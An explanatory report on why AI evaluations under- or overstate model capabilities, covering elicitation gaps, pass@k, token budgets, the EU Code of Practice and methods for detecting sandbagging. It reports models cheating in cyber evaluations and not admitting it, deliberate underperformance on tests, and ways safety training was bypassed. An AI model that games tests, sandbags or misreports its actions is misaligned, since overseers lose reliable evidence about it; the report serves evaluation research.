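# Technical weaknesses behind many AI risks: hidden capabilities, unreliable behaviour and opaque internals

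## Why weaknesses in one model affect many kinds of harm

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as drafting letters, answering medical questions, writing software and operating a computer. Many products can run on one such model, so a technical weakness in it can contribute to harms as different as a wrong diagnosis and a cyberattack. Three such weaknesses recur in scientific assessments: tests can miss what a model is able to do, the model can fail without warning or behave differently in unfamiliar conditions, and nobody can yet tell from its internals why it acts as it does.

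### How developers build a model and a system

A model starts as a neural network, a program that passes data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and a large model has billions or even trillions of them. Programmers don't set the weights by hand. In pre-training, the first stage, the developer feeds the network an enormous collection of text, images or sound, much of it from the internet. A language model usually learns to predict the next word. When it predicts badly, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have given a better answer, and it repeats this millions of times. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is a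 base model, which is fluent and has broad knowledge but isn't trained for a particular job.

Fine-tuning makes the base model usable by training it further on a smaller, selected set of data. The developer may show the model examples of good answers, reward outputs that human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, reward answers that a computer verifies as correct. Developers also use fine-tuning to train the model to refuse dangerous requests.

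The developer then places the model in a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes inputs and outputs. Filters that block harmful requests are also part of the system. Readers of a test result need to know whether the testers examined the model or the system. Testers who examine only the model learn little about how well the filters work. If they test the finished product instead, they learn little about what the model could do for someone who had removed the filters.

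A prompt is the input that a person or program submits to a model, such as a question or an image. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare systems. For example, GPQA tests systems on graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench tests them on repairing real software. An agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little or no human oversight. It relies on a scaffold, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. A chatbot can describe a holiday itinerary, while an agent can also find and buy the flights.

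### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do when used in a particular way. Bengio (2024) points out in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that researchers never observe a capability directly. They see outputs in particular circumstances and form an impression of what the system can do. Some models were already on the market when users discovered that an instruction to "think step-by-step" improved their reasoning, and a model can do things with a web browser that it cannot do without one. A statement that a model "can" or "cannot" do something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts.

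A propensity is what a model tends to do when nothing forces the outcome, which can be far from what it is able to do. A model might be able to write working malware and still decline almost every request for it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) cites a finding that fine-tuning GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on only ten examples of harmful text could undo its safeguards. Ten examples are too few to teach a model much about any subject, so the earlier safety training had probably left the ability in place and changed only how readily the model used it.

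A test that counts refusals measures a model's propensity to refuse, so even a long run of refusals is poor evidence that the model lacks the skill to do what was asked. Similarly, a high score on a hacking benchmark shows that a model can break into the test machines when told to, but not how often it would try something similar during ordinary work.

### Risks, risk factors and the list of seven

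In these assessments, a risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A risk factor is a condition that raises either one without being a harm itself. For example, poor cybersecurity at an AI company injures nobody by itself, but it makes a model easier to steal, and a thief could use it in many different ways. Similarly, a model that nobody understands may run for years without hurting anyone, but its opacity makes several kinds of accident harder to foresee.

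The 2024 document was the interim edition of an assessment that came out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It drew on 75 experts, including a panel that 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated. Bengio's interim edition names seven technical risk factors, each of which contributes to many risks:

1. People can apply general-purpose systems in so many ways and contexts that developers struggle to test and assure them for every realistic use.
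2. Developers have a very limited understanding of how their models work internally.
3. Systems can act on goals that their developers did not intend, despite testing and attempts at mitigation.
4. A faulty system can reach very large numbers of users quickly, so that the harm is rapid and global.
5. Methods of evaluation and risk assessment are immature, and they can take a great deal of time, money and expertise.
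6. Developers cannot prevent overtly harmful behaviour in all circumstances, even after debugging.
7. Some developers are building systems that act with increasing autonomy and less human oversight.

Immature evaluation, failures that developers cannot rule out and limited understanding of internals all restrict how much anyone can know about a model before relying on it. They also make one another worse. Understanding a model's internals would partly make up for limited tests, and exhaustive tests would partly make up for opaque internals, but developers have neither. They see a sample of the model's behaviour and must guess at the rest. According to Bengio's interim edition, some researchers had called for measures that exclude every overtly harmful behaviour in every situation, but developers could not yet exclude even one specific behaviour across the situations they could foresee, such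 as users deliberately trying to get round the safeguards.

The other four factors mostly make the problem larger. A model with a wide range of uses can fail in more situations, and pursuing unintended goals is one way it can fail. Rapid spread makes a failure more severe, and when a model acts autonomously, the person who might have caught the failure is no longer involved.

Bengio's January 2025 edition replaced the earlier list of seven factors with six technical challenges. It merged unintended goals with overtly harmful behaviour, put autonomous agents first, and called immature evaluation the "evaluation gap". The term meant that safety tests were not thorough enough for the company commitments and government frameworks that relied on them, so a model could pass and still be unsafe. For example, users found ways round the safety training of o1, an OpenAI model that writes out reasoning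 before it answers, within days of its release.

By February 2026, the separate technical list was gone. Bengio and colleagues describe ten challenges in four categories. Three of the categories concern information, markets and institutions. The other, gaps in scientific understanding, includes training objectives that capture only part of what developers intend, outputs that nobody can reliably explain, and the evaluation gap. Dependence on a few models moved to the institutional category. Autonomy no longer has its own heading, but agents appear throughout the discussion of reliability and liability.

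The meaning of "evaluation gap" has changed. In the 2026 edition, it means that results from pre-release tests fail to predict how useful or risky a model is in real use, which is a broader problem than weak safety testing. This report uses the broader sense from here on. When comparing documents from different years, it helps to check which sense each one uses.

Researchers had not solved the underlying problems when the rearrangement was made. All three editions, published as models' capabilities advanced rapidly, report that computer scientists cannot guarantee that a model will not behave in a given harmful way. The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with growing capabilities.

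### One flaw behind many failures

Many products share a few models largely because of cost. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, while Bengio's January 2025 edition puts the cost of answering one more query with GPT-4 at a few cents. Almost any business can afford to use such a model but very few organisations can afford to develop one, so a company that wants a customer-service assistant usually rents or downloads another company's model and builds on it. Its product inherits much of the model's behaviour, including faults that neither company has noticed.

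Chatbots tend to agree with their users. Developers often train models on the approval of human raters, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the training can reward agreement over truth. In a health service, such a model may endorse a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis, and in a programming tool it may praise a design that will lose data. The health service and the software firm would file different incident reports, and neither report would show that the failures were related. Safety engineers call a single fault behind several failures a common cause. Bengio and colleagues use the terms "single points of failure" and "shared vulnerabilities".

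Sharing a model makes it much more likely that many systems are flawed at the same time. Suppose ten hospitals each use an assistant to sort incoming patients, and each assistant has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. If ten firms built the assistants independently, the chance that all ten are flawed is 0.01 to the power of ten, or one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten run on the same model and any flaw would lie in that model, the chance is 1%. The average number of flawed assistants is 0.1 in both cases, and sharing even lowers the chance that at least one hospital has a flawed assistant, from about 9.6% to 1%. But if the shared model is flawed, all ten hospitals have the flaw and none can fall back on a neighbour's sound assistant.

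Real cases fall between these extremes. Companies customise the models they build on, and a customised version may lack a flaw that the original has. But separately developed models can converge on similar ways of processing information, so buying from two suppliers may give less protection than it seems to. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct a flaw for every user at once, but if it has published the weights for download, it cannot recall the copies.

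Engineers have long built products with shared parts. A defective component can ground a whole fleet of aircraft, and a bug in widely used software can expose thousands of companies. But these products have blueprints, which general-purpose models lack. The aircraft manufacturer has drawings that show what the component does, which planes carry it and what else depends on it. Complex software can be explained in a similar way. The developers of a web search engine can say what individual files and lines of code are for, and can investigate why a particular result appeared. Mature safety-critical industries often also require a system to meet a numerical threshold for reliability.

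A model's abilities come from weights that are adjusted automatically, and no designer assigns a function to any of them. Bengio's interim edition compares current understanding of these models to that of brains or cells, rather than aeroplanes or power plants. A single piece of information is spread across many units, so when a model fails, there is usually no part that an engineer can take out and inspect, and the developer cannot easily list the other behaviours that share the cause. Fine-tuning may suppress the reported form of a failure but leave another form intact. For example, researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. It is therefore harder to tell how many behaviours a flaw affects in a model than in a machine. Some researchers hope to build systems that are "safe by design" by checking outputs that people can interpret instead of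 internal states that they cannot, but nobody had achieved this for a leading model when the interim edition appeared.

### Why a test score can be too low and too high

No blueprint explains how a model works, so most of what people know about it comes from testing. The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Bengio et al., 2024) noted that test scores can mislead in two directions. Testers may underestimate a model, since someone may later find a better way to use it, or overestimate it, since its performance may not hold up in other contexts.

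The elicitation gap is the first of these errors. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best on a task, through prompting, tools, extra computation or training. The gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and the best performance achievable with a stated level of effort. It varies with that effort, since a well-funded team may get better results than a hobbyist. One cause of the gap is limiting the resources used for testing. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of talks from the research organisation FAR.AI, lists evaluations that use a fraction of the computing power of real deployment among the field's inadequate tools.

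The evaluation gap is the difference between how a model performs on tests and how it performs outside them. Benchmark scores often overstate how useful a model is, because benchmark tasks leave out much of the complexity of real work.

The same test score can understate what a model can do and overstate how well it will perform in use. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 security exercises in a standard test. A determined team spends two weeks improving the scaffold and allowing more attempts, and the agent then solves 65 of the same exercises. Relative to that effort, the elicitation gap is 25 points. The team next tries the improved agent on 100 jobs of the same kind in a company's actual network, which has undocumented software and half-finished repairs, and it completes 15. The original score of 40 therefore understated what the agent could do on the exercises and overstated how well it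 would do in the network. Better elicitation can even widen the difference between test results and performance in use. Here it raised the test score to 65, which is further from 15 than the original score was.

The two errors do not cancel out, because they matter for different decisions. A government that wants to know whether a model could help an attacker needs to know roughly the most that a capable and patient person could get out of it, so an elicitation gap is the more serious error. A hospital deciding whether to buy an assistant needs to know how it will perform on an ordinary day with ordinary staff, so a score that experts obtained after two weeks of tuning may be of little use.

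## Finding out the most a model can do

The security agent's elicitation gap of 25 points was measured against what one team achieved in two weeks, so a formal definition of the gap has to specify the resources available for elicitation.

### A gap relative to a budget

Let a method m be everything that a tester chooses: the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, the computation and any further training. Let S(m) be the model's score with that method on a fixed set of tasks, and cost(m) what the method uses up. For a budget B:

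S*(B) = the highest S(m) among all methods with cost(m) ≤ B

elicitation gap at B = S*(B) − S(m₀)

Here m₀ is the method the testers used. B is a list of limits on money, staff time, tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and access to the weights. S*(B) cannot fall as B grows, because every method that fits a small budget also fits a larger one.

Nobody can compute S*(B), because that would require trying every prompt and every program. Testers can only find some method that works well, and its score is a lower bound on S*(B). A model that breaks into a test machine once can do so under those conditions, but a hundred failures could mean either that it lacks the ability or that the testers missed the prompt that would have worked. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a company's evaluation measures what the company's own prompts, scaffold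 and fine-tuning budget brought out, and an outsider with a better scaffold or more computing power can exceed that score.

An upper bound would be more reassuring but is much harder to get. Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, works out what it would take. The behaviours that testers have already obtained form an inner bound on what a system can do at a given budget, and this is the only bound testers have in practice. Specially designed probe tasks would give an outer bound, and testers could stop once the two nearly met. However, the number of probes needed can grow exponentially with the number of distinct situations in the tasks, and for some kinds of open-ended work no finite number is enough.

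Even the lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, checked its cyber evaluations for out-of-scope actions, which it calls cheating. Every model it checked attempted some, and the models did not reliably report them when asked. Testers therefore need to read the transcripts of successful runs as well as failed ones.

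### Prompts, answer formats and worked examples

The cheapest way to raise a model's score is to write a clearer prompt, which takes a few hours of staff time and almost no computing power. The effect can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. On commonsense questions, all 12 fine-tuned versions they examined showed a deficit of 3.0 percentage points against the base model, which suggested that the training had made the models forget something. When they asked the same questions in a constrained answer format, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points. The fine-tuned models still had the ability, but the original format had hidden it.

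Evaluators can detect this problem by counting the answers that the scoring program could not find. Kirouane and Petrocheilos told every model to finish with a specific answer line. One fine-tuned version of OpenAI's open model Gpt-OSS-20B left out the line on 35% of the mathematics questions. Its accuracy was 74.6% on all the mathematics questions and 92.2% on those where it wrote the line. The higher figure may overstate the model's ability, because the model may write the line more often on easy questions. Even so, the 74.6% clearly reflects both failures at mathematics and failures to follow instructions.

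Refusals similarly distort scores if the scorer marks them as wrong answers. A careful evaluator reports refusals separately, then repeats the test on the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which developers often call a helpful-only model.

Worked examples in a prompt show the model what a good answer looks like, but they take up space and someone has to write or check them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested base models on three judgement tasks, such as deciding whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct. Without examples, accuracy was often no better than random guessing, even with a highly optimised prompt. Accuracy was much higher when the models were fine-tuned or prompted with many correctly labelled examples.

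Worked examples need correct labels. In another of the team's experiments, a model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. With correct labels, it reached 80% accuracy, compared with an estimated 60% for people. But the human annotators had labelled only 53.8% of the training examples correctly, and prompting the model with their labels did not bring out its full ability. If worked examples don't improve a model's performance, an evaluator should check the labels before concluding that the model cannot learn the task.

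### Repeated sampling and pass@k

A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so testers can simply try again. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 5%, the chance that all k = 50 attempts fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so pass@50 is about 92%. Someone who can run the model 50 times and recognise a successful attempt will very probably get one, even though the model fails 19 times out of 20.

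Testers don't know p. They make n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c successes, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is therefore the chance that k attempts chosen at random all failed. For example, with 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the simpler formula gives 49%, and on average this method underestimates pass@k.

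The estimator is correct on average, but its estimates are rough when there are only a few successes. Suppose the true success rate is 5% and a tester makes 100 attempts. The tester could plausibly get 3 or 8 successes by chance, which would give pass@50 estimates of 88% and 99.7% respectively.

Testers should calculate pass@k for each task and then take the average, because the average success rate for single attempts doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks. A rate of 5% might mean that the model has a 5% chance on every task, or that it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest. In the second case, pass@50 is still 5%.

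Someone must also be able to recognise a success. An attacker can see whether a piece of code opened the target machine, but a patient who receives 50 different diagnoses cannot tell which is right. Imperfect checking also inflates the result. If an automatic grader wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, it will accept at least one of 50 bad answers about 39% of the time. Another common mistake is to run the model with so little randomness that the attempts are near copies of each other, which makes 50 attempts worth little more than one. (Success on every one of several runs is a different measure, which belongs to reliability.)

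Fifty attempts cost up to fifty times as much as one, and the same money could instead pay for a single longer attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with ten short runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. At the largest token budgets, the ten short runs did better on average on all five benchmarks in the comparison, by 3 to 28 points. At small budgets they did worse on most of the benchmarks, because each run ended before the model had made enough progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on the mathematics benchmark three of them did better with one long run.

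### Tools, scaffolds and token budgets

Tools let a model run code, search files or try out an attack, but skilled engineers can take days or weeks to build a good scaffold to manage them. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used a simple scaffold, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. On the tasks that needed tools, the model could use a command line and Python. When the record of a run grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary so that it could continue beyond the amount of text it can process at once. Without such a feature, a model may be unable to use all of a large token budget.

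A faulty scaffold can make a capable model look incapable. In the Greek study, a software bug left a stray marker at the front of otherwise correct answers, and the automatic judge marked them wrong. As a result, fine-tuning at first appeared to have damaged one model's grammar. After Kirouane and Petrocheilos fixed the bug, the same outputs showed an improvement. Evaluators find such faults by checking a sample of failed runs for missing software, error messages from tools, blocked network connections and time limits. McFadyen and colleagues repeated every run in which a single call to the model reached a 90-minute limit.

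The token budget caps how long the model can work on a task. McFadyen's team, based mainly at AISI, tested models released between May 2025 and March 2026 with budgets well above the usual ones. The table gives their results on five benchmarks. The fourth column shows the average gain from raising the budget, and the last compares one long run with ten short runs that use the same total number of tokens.

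| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain in points | One long run → ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 63% → 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 42% → 61% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 66% → 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67% → 70% |
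| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50% → 78% |

The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems and varied greatly between models. The gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already generous. According to AISI's later summary of this research, *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the software tasks by about 25%, an improvement that an evaluation stopping at 1 million tokens would miss.

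The most direct sign that a token budget was too small is a high share of runs that ended because they ran out of tokens. When models received no feedback on their answers, 34% of runs on TerminalBench ended this way. None did on HealthBench, where the models had started repeating themselves instead.

Feedback also affects the score. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly within a run. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 9 points without feedback and 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct. The 25-point gain is realistic for a programmer with an automatic test, but less so for someone with an open question and no answer key. The team also credited each run with its best submission, and scores fell on most benchmarks when they counted only the first or last one.

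### How a token cap affected AISI's cyber results

AISI summarises a model's cyber ability as a time horizon, the length of task the model completes with a given probability. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses a success rate of 80% and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. In February, AISI had estimated that the horizon under those conditions had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded that trend.

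AISI says that the cap and a simple scaffold understate what the models can do. It kept both to make results comparable across years, and because success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once the testers removed the cap.

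The later summary estimates that increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the suite took experts about 12 hours when the institute described it in May, so the 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, but it is much less doubtful that the horizon increased. For models from the preceding year, the trend in horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A low cap can therefore lead evaluators to underestimate both the ability of the latest model and the speed of progress.

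A cap on tokens rules out the longest tasks first. In AISI's cyber tests and the software tests of METR, an independent evaluation group, agents needed thousands of tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person a minute, millions for tasks that would take an hour and billions for tasks that would take a week. "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert around 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

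Each extra run need not be very expensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. But success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each further gain of the same size required about twice the budget.

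### Fine-tuning and compute-equivalent gain

Fine-tuning a model for a test requires access to its weights or to a training service, a set of suitable examples and people who know how to use them. It can teach the model the format of a task, stop it refusing or help it combine knowledge that prompting only partly draws out. It may also bring out ability that the model is deliberately withholding, a problem that needs separate checks.

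Fine-tuning is usually the most expensive of these methods, but it costs little compared with building a model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts the typical cost at less than 1% of that of the original training. The paper reviews five kinds of improvement to trained models: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and generating data for further training. Each kind helped on different tasks, so the researchers needed a common unit to compare them.

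The review measured each enhancement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation a developer would need to get the same improvement without the enhancement. Suppose a model scores 50%, and a new scaffold raises that to 60%. If training the model with five times the computation would also have raised its score to 60%, the scaffold's gain is 5. Most of the enhancements had gains above 5, and some exceeded 20.

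These numbers are dated, because the review came before both the reasoning models of late 2024 and agents that work through millions of tokens. It also drew on published results instead of new experiments. Readers can't simply multiply the gains, since two enhancements with gains of 5 each may fix the same weakness and together give a gain of little more than 5. But the review showed that a model can improve a great deal after training ends, and that many different people can make the improvements.

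Fine-tuning can also fail by chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. A tester who ran only the second would have badly underestimated the method. That run also omitted the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so a format check would have revealed the problem. Evaluators who rely on fine-tuning should repeat it with several seeds and test whether the model has kept its general skills.

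### Deciding when the effort was enough

Because S*(B) is unknown, evaluators need some reason to stop searching for better methods. They also need to avoid overestimating it. A team that tries many prompts and reports the best score has partly chosen the luckiest prompt. Suppose 100 prompts each have a true success rate of 50%, and the team scores each on 50 tasks. If the random errors were independent, the best prompt would be expected to score about 68%. The real inflation is usually smaller because the prompts share the same tasks, but it can still make a supposed lower bound too high. The solution is to develop and choose the method on one set of tasks and report its score on another.

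Diminishing returns are a natural reason to stop. McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast the score was still rising at the limit of their budget:

growth at the cap = [score at the full budget − score at half the budget] / log₁₀(2)

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and the team called growth weak if it was below 1. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, growth counts as weak only if the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points. This test is strict, because with 100 tasks and five runs of each, two successes in the second half of the budget are enough for growth not to count as weak. All six models were still improving by this rule on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and so were all ten on AISI's short cyber tasks at 50 million.

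A flat curve only shows that one way of using the budget has stopped helping. On HealthBench, longer runs barely improved results, but ten separate attempts raised the pass rate from 50% to 78%. The curve can also flatten for opposite reasons. On "The Last Ones", it levelled off for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model seemed unable to get any further, and for Mythos Preview because it was already completing most of the steps. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that increasing them no longer lets a model solve harder tasks.

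Irregular proposed a stopping rule based on cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high at small budgets, where almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra money goes into attempts that fail anyway. AISI suggests looking for the lowest point. This is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can end the search for a model's abilities too early. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every run used its full allowance, a success would take 40 million tokens at the small budget and 167 million at the large one. A tester who therefore used only the small budget would miss the tasks that the model needs more tokens to complete.

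The appropriate budget depends on whom the test is meant to represent. A test of misuse should have a budget that matches what a plausible attacker could spend, while a test of a commercial product should reflect the tools and prices that customers will have. Plotting score against budget can serve both purposes, since the lower end of the curve shows what many people could do cheaply and the upper end shows what a well-funded group could do. Some developers already promise to match attackers. Under one safety framework, the testing effort should extend to the resources of the actors in each threat scenario. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives that framework 75% on this point and notes that it does not specify those resources. Without that detail, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer kept the promise.

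Finally, the judgement needs a safety margin, because users will keep finding better methods after a model's release. Tokens may also become cheaper, and developers may update the model. After its first tests, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had previously finished this simulated attack on an industrial control system. Suppose a developer has decided that a score of 40% on some test would require stronger safeguards, and its new model scores 28%. If the best scores for its earlier models rose by 15 points in the year after release, a similar rise would take the new model to 43%, so the developer should prepare the safeguards now.

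The margin matters most when the developer publishes the weights, because the developer can then no longer watch for new techniques or restrict access. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* therefore makes thorough testing a duty before such a release.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns several of these ideas into commitments. Its safety chapter applies to providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Code is voluntary, and companies can comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026.

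Appendix 3.2 of the safety chapter requires providers that sign the Code to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, and to minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model during tests. Examples of these methods include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and adapting computation, scaffolds and tools. Providers' elicitation must at least match the abilities of the relevant misuse actors and reflect the expected context of use, including planned products and known uses of similar models.

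The chapter also requires that evaluation teams have enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that would artificially lower the results. The Code describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for evaluation for most risks and methods. When a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, its safety margin must allow for under-elicitation and for improvements in capability after the assessment.

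The provider must explain to the EU's AI Office how it elicited the model and describe the margin. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples may be enough to expose a tool that fails every time, but there is a 59% chance that none of them would show a fault that affects one run in ten.

The Code sets no minimum token budget, number of attempts or size of margin. This lets the standard rise with the state of the art, but two providers can make very different efforts and both claim to comply. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compares the Code's requirements with the practices eight developers report, including flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in tests related to chemical, biological,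 radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Whether enough effort makes any ability appear

Critics can reasonably object that unlimited elicitation makes every model seem capable of everything. If a model has any chance of succeeding at a task, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) approaches 100% as k grows. By this measure, even a program that typed random characters would eventually produce a working cyberattack. Fine-tuning on enough solutions can also teach a model a skill it didn't have, and a helpful prompt can contain part of the answer.

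In *STaD*, An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) divided problems in mathematics and date arithmetic into steps and gave models the results of the first few. They call this scaffolding, in the teacher's sense of temporary support. Scores rose on all three of their benchmarks. When they replaced the supplied results with uninformative text, accuracy fell from 100% to about 12%. They use the method to locate the steps that a model cannot manage, and do not treat the higher scores as greater capability. An evaluator should be equally cautious about scores obtained after an expert has written hints into a prompt.

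To meet this objection, a capability claim must state its budget, including any human help. The random typist is no threat, because no actor could make enough attempts. Other people can test a claim that a model solves 80% of a set of tasks within 50 attempts, at a total cost of $500 and with an automatic checker, and they can compare that budget with a real attacker's resources. Many abilities also fail to appear within a stated budget. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked a model to judge which of two poems was better. Their method for drawing out a model's existing concepts did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. Liu proves a related limit. If two situations look identical to a system but require opposite answers, and they are equally common, further reasoning cannot raise the system's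 average accuracy above 50% without new information.

Testers can use a control to show how much of a result is due to the model. They give the same scaffold, hints and token budget to an older or weaker model. If that model does equally well, the people who built the scaffold probably supplied most of the skill.

Fine-tuning remains the hardest case because it is difficult to tell whether it has revealed an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. The difference matters to scientists studying what a model learned in its original training, but it matters less for assessing misuse, since an attacker who can cheaply teach a model a missing skill is dangerous too. Whether the attacker could get the fine-tuning data is more important. If the testers used confidential examples from leading experts, their result may overstate what others could achieve.

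One of AISI's estimates is an example of a properly limited claim. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task and the institute's test setup, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in its suite.

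## Checking whether a model is holding back

AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 assumes that the model was not sandbagging. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. The word comes from sport, where a player may hide their real level to gain an advantage later.

A model can hold back because someone else wants it to, or by accident. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares a developer who hides a model's abilities from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' emissions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge may leave the knowledge in place and only stop the model from showing it.

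An instruction alone can make some models hold back. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers measured models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and then told the models to aim for a particular accuracy. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to such instructions.

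### Four causes of a low score

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers used a poor method, that the model refused, or that it underperformed on purpose. The table lists evidence that would point to each cause.

| Cause | What raises the score | What else testers would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Nothing within the budget, including training on good examples | Similar errors on dangerous and harmless versions of a task |
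| Poor elicitation | Better prompts, tools, answer formats or token budgets | Unreadable answers, tool errors, runs that hit a limit |
| Refusal | Testing a helpful-only version | Text that declines the task |
| Deliberate underperformance | Removing the reason to underperform, or training on good examples | A drop when the task carries a "dangerous" label, scores below chance, or a stated intention to fail |

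Refusals are the easiest to identify because they appear in the transcript. But Taylor and colleagues warn that training a model not to refuse may lead it to underperform silently instead, so testers can't assume that a helpful-only model is performing as well as it can. Inability is the hardest to establish because testers must first rule out every other explanation.

Training on good examples raises a low score whether it came from poor elicitation or sandbagging. One way to separate the two is to keep the questions the same but change what the model is told about the test, which could change its reasons for underperforming. *Propensities Please* (2026) uses a harmless task, shown either alone or with a note presenting it as part of a fictional dangerous-capability evaluation. Inability cannot explain a gap between the two scores, because the task is identical. Testers still have to count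 refusals separately, and they could use a neutral note of the same length to check whether extra text alone lowers the score. The comparison also fails if the model suspects a dangerous-capability test in both conditions.

A second approach comes from clinical psychology, where examiners need to identify patients who exaggerate memory loss. Someone who knows nothing will get about 25% of four-option questions right. As *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains, a score well below that requires knowledge, because the respondent must recognise the right answer to avoid it. On 100 such questions, a guesser would score 16 or less about 2% of the time, and 10 or less well under 0.1% of the time.

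However, when researchers told small models to underperform, the models favoured particular answer positions rather than avoiding correct answers as these patients do. A model that always picks option B scores about 25% if the right answers are evenly spread across four options, which looks like ignorance. Testers can shuffle the options and check whether the model still prefers one position. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cautions that a more sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer spread of real guessing.

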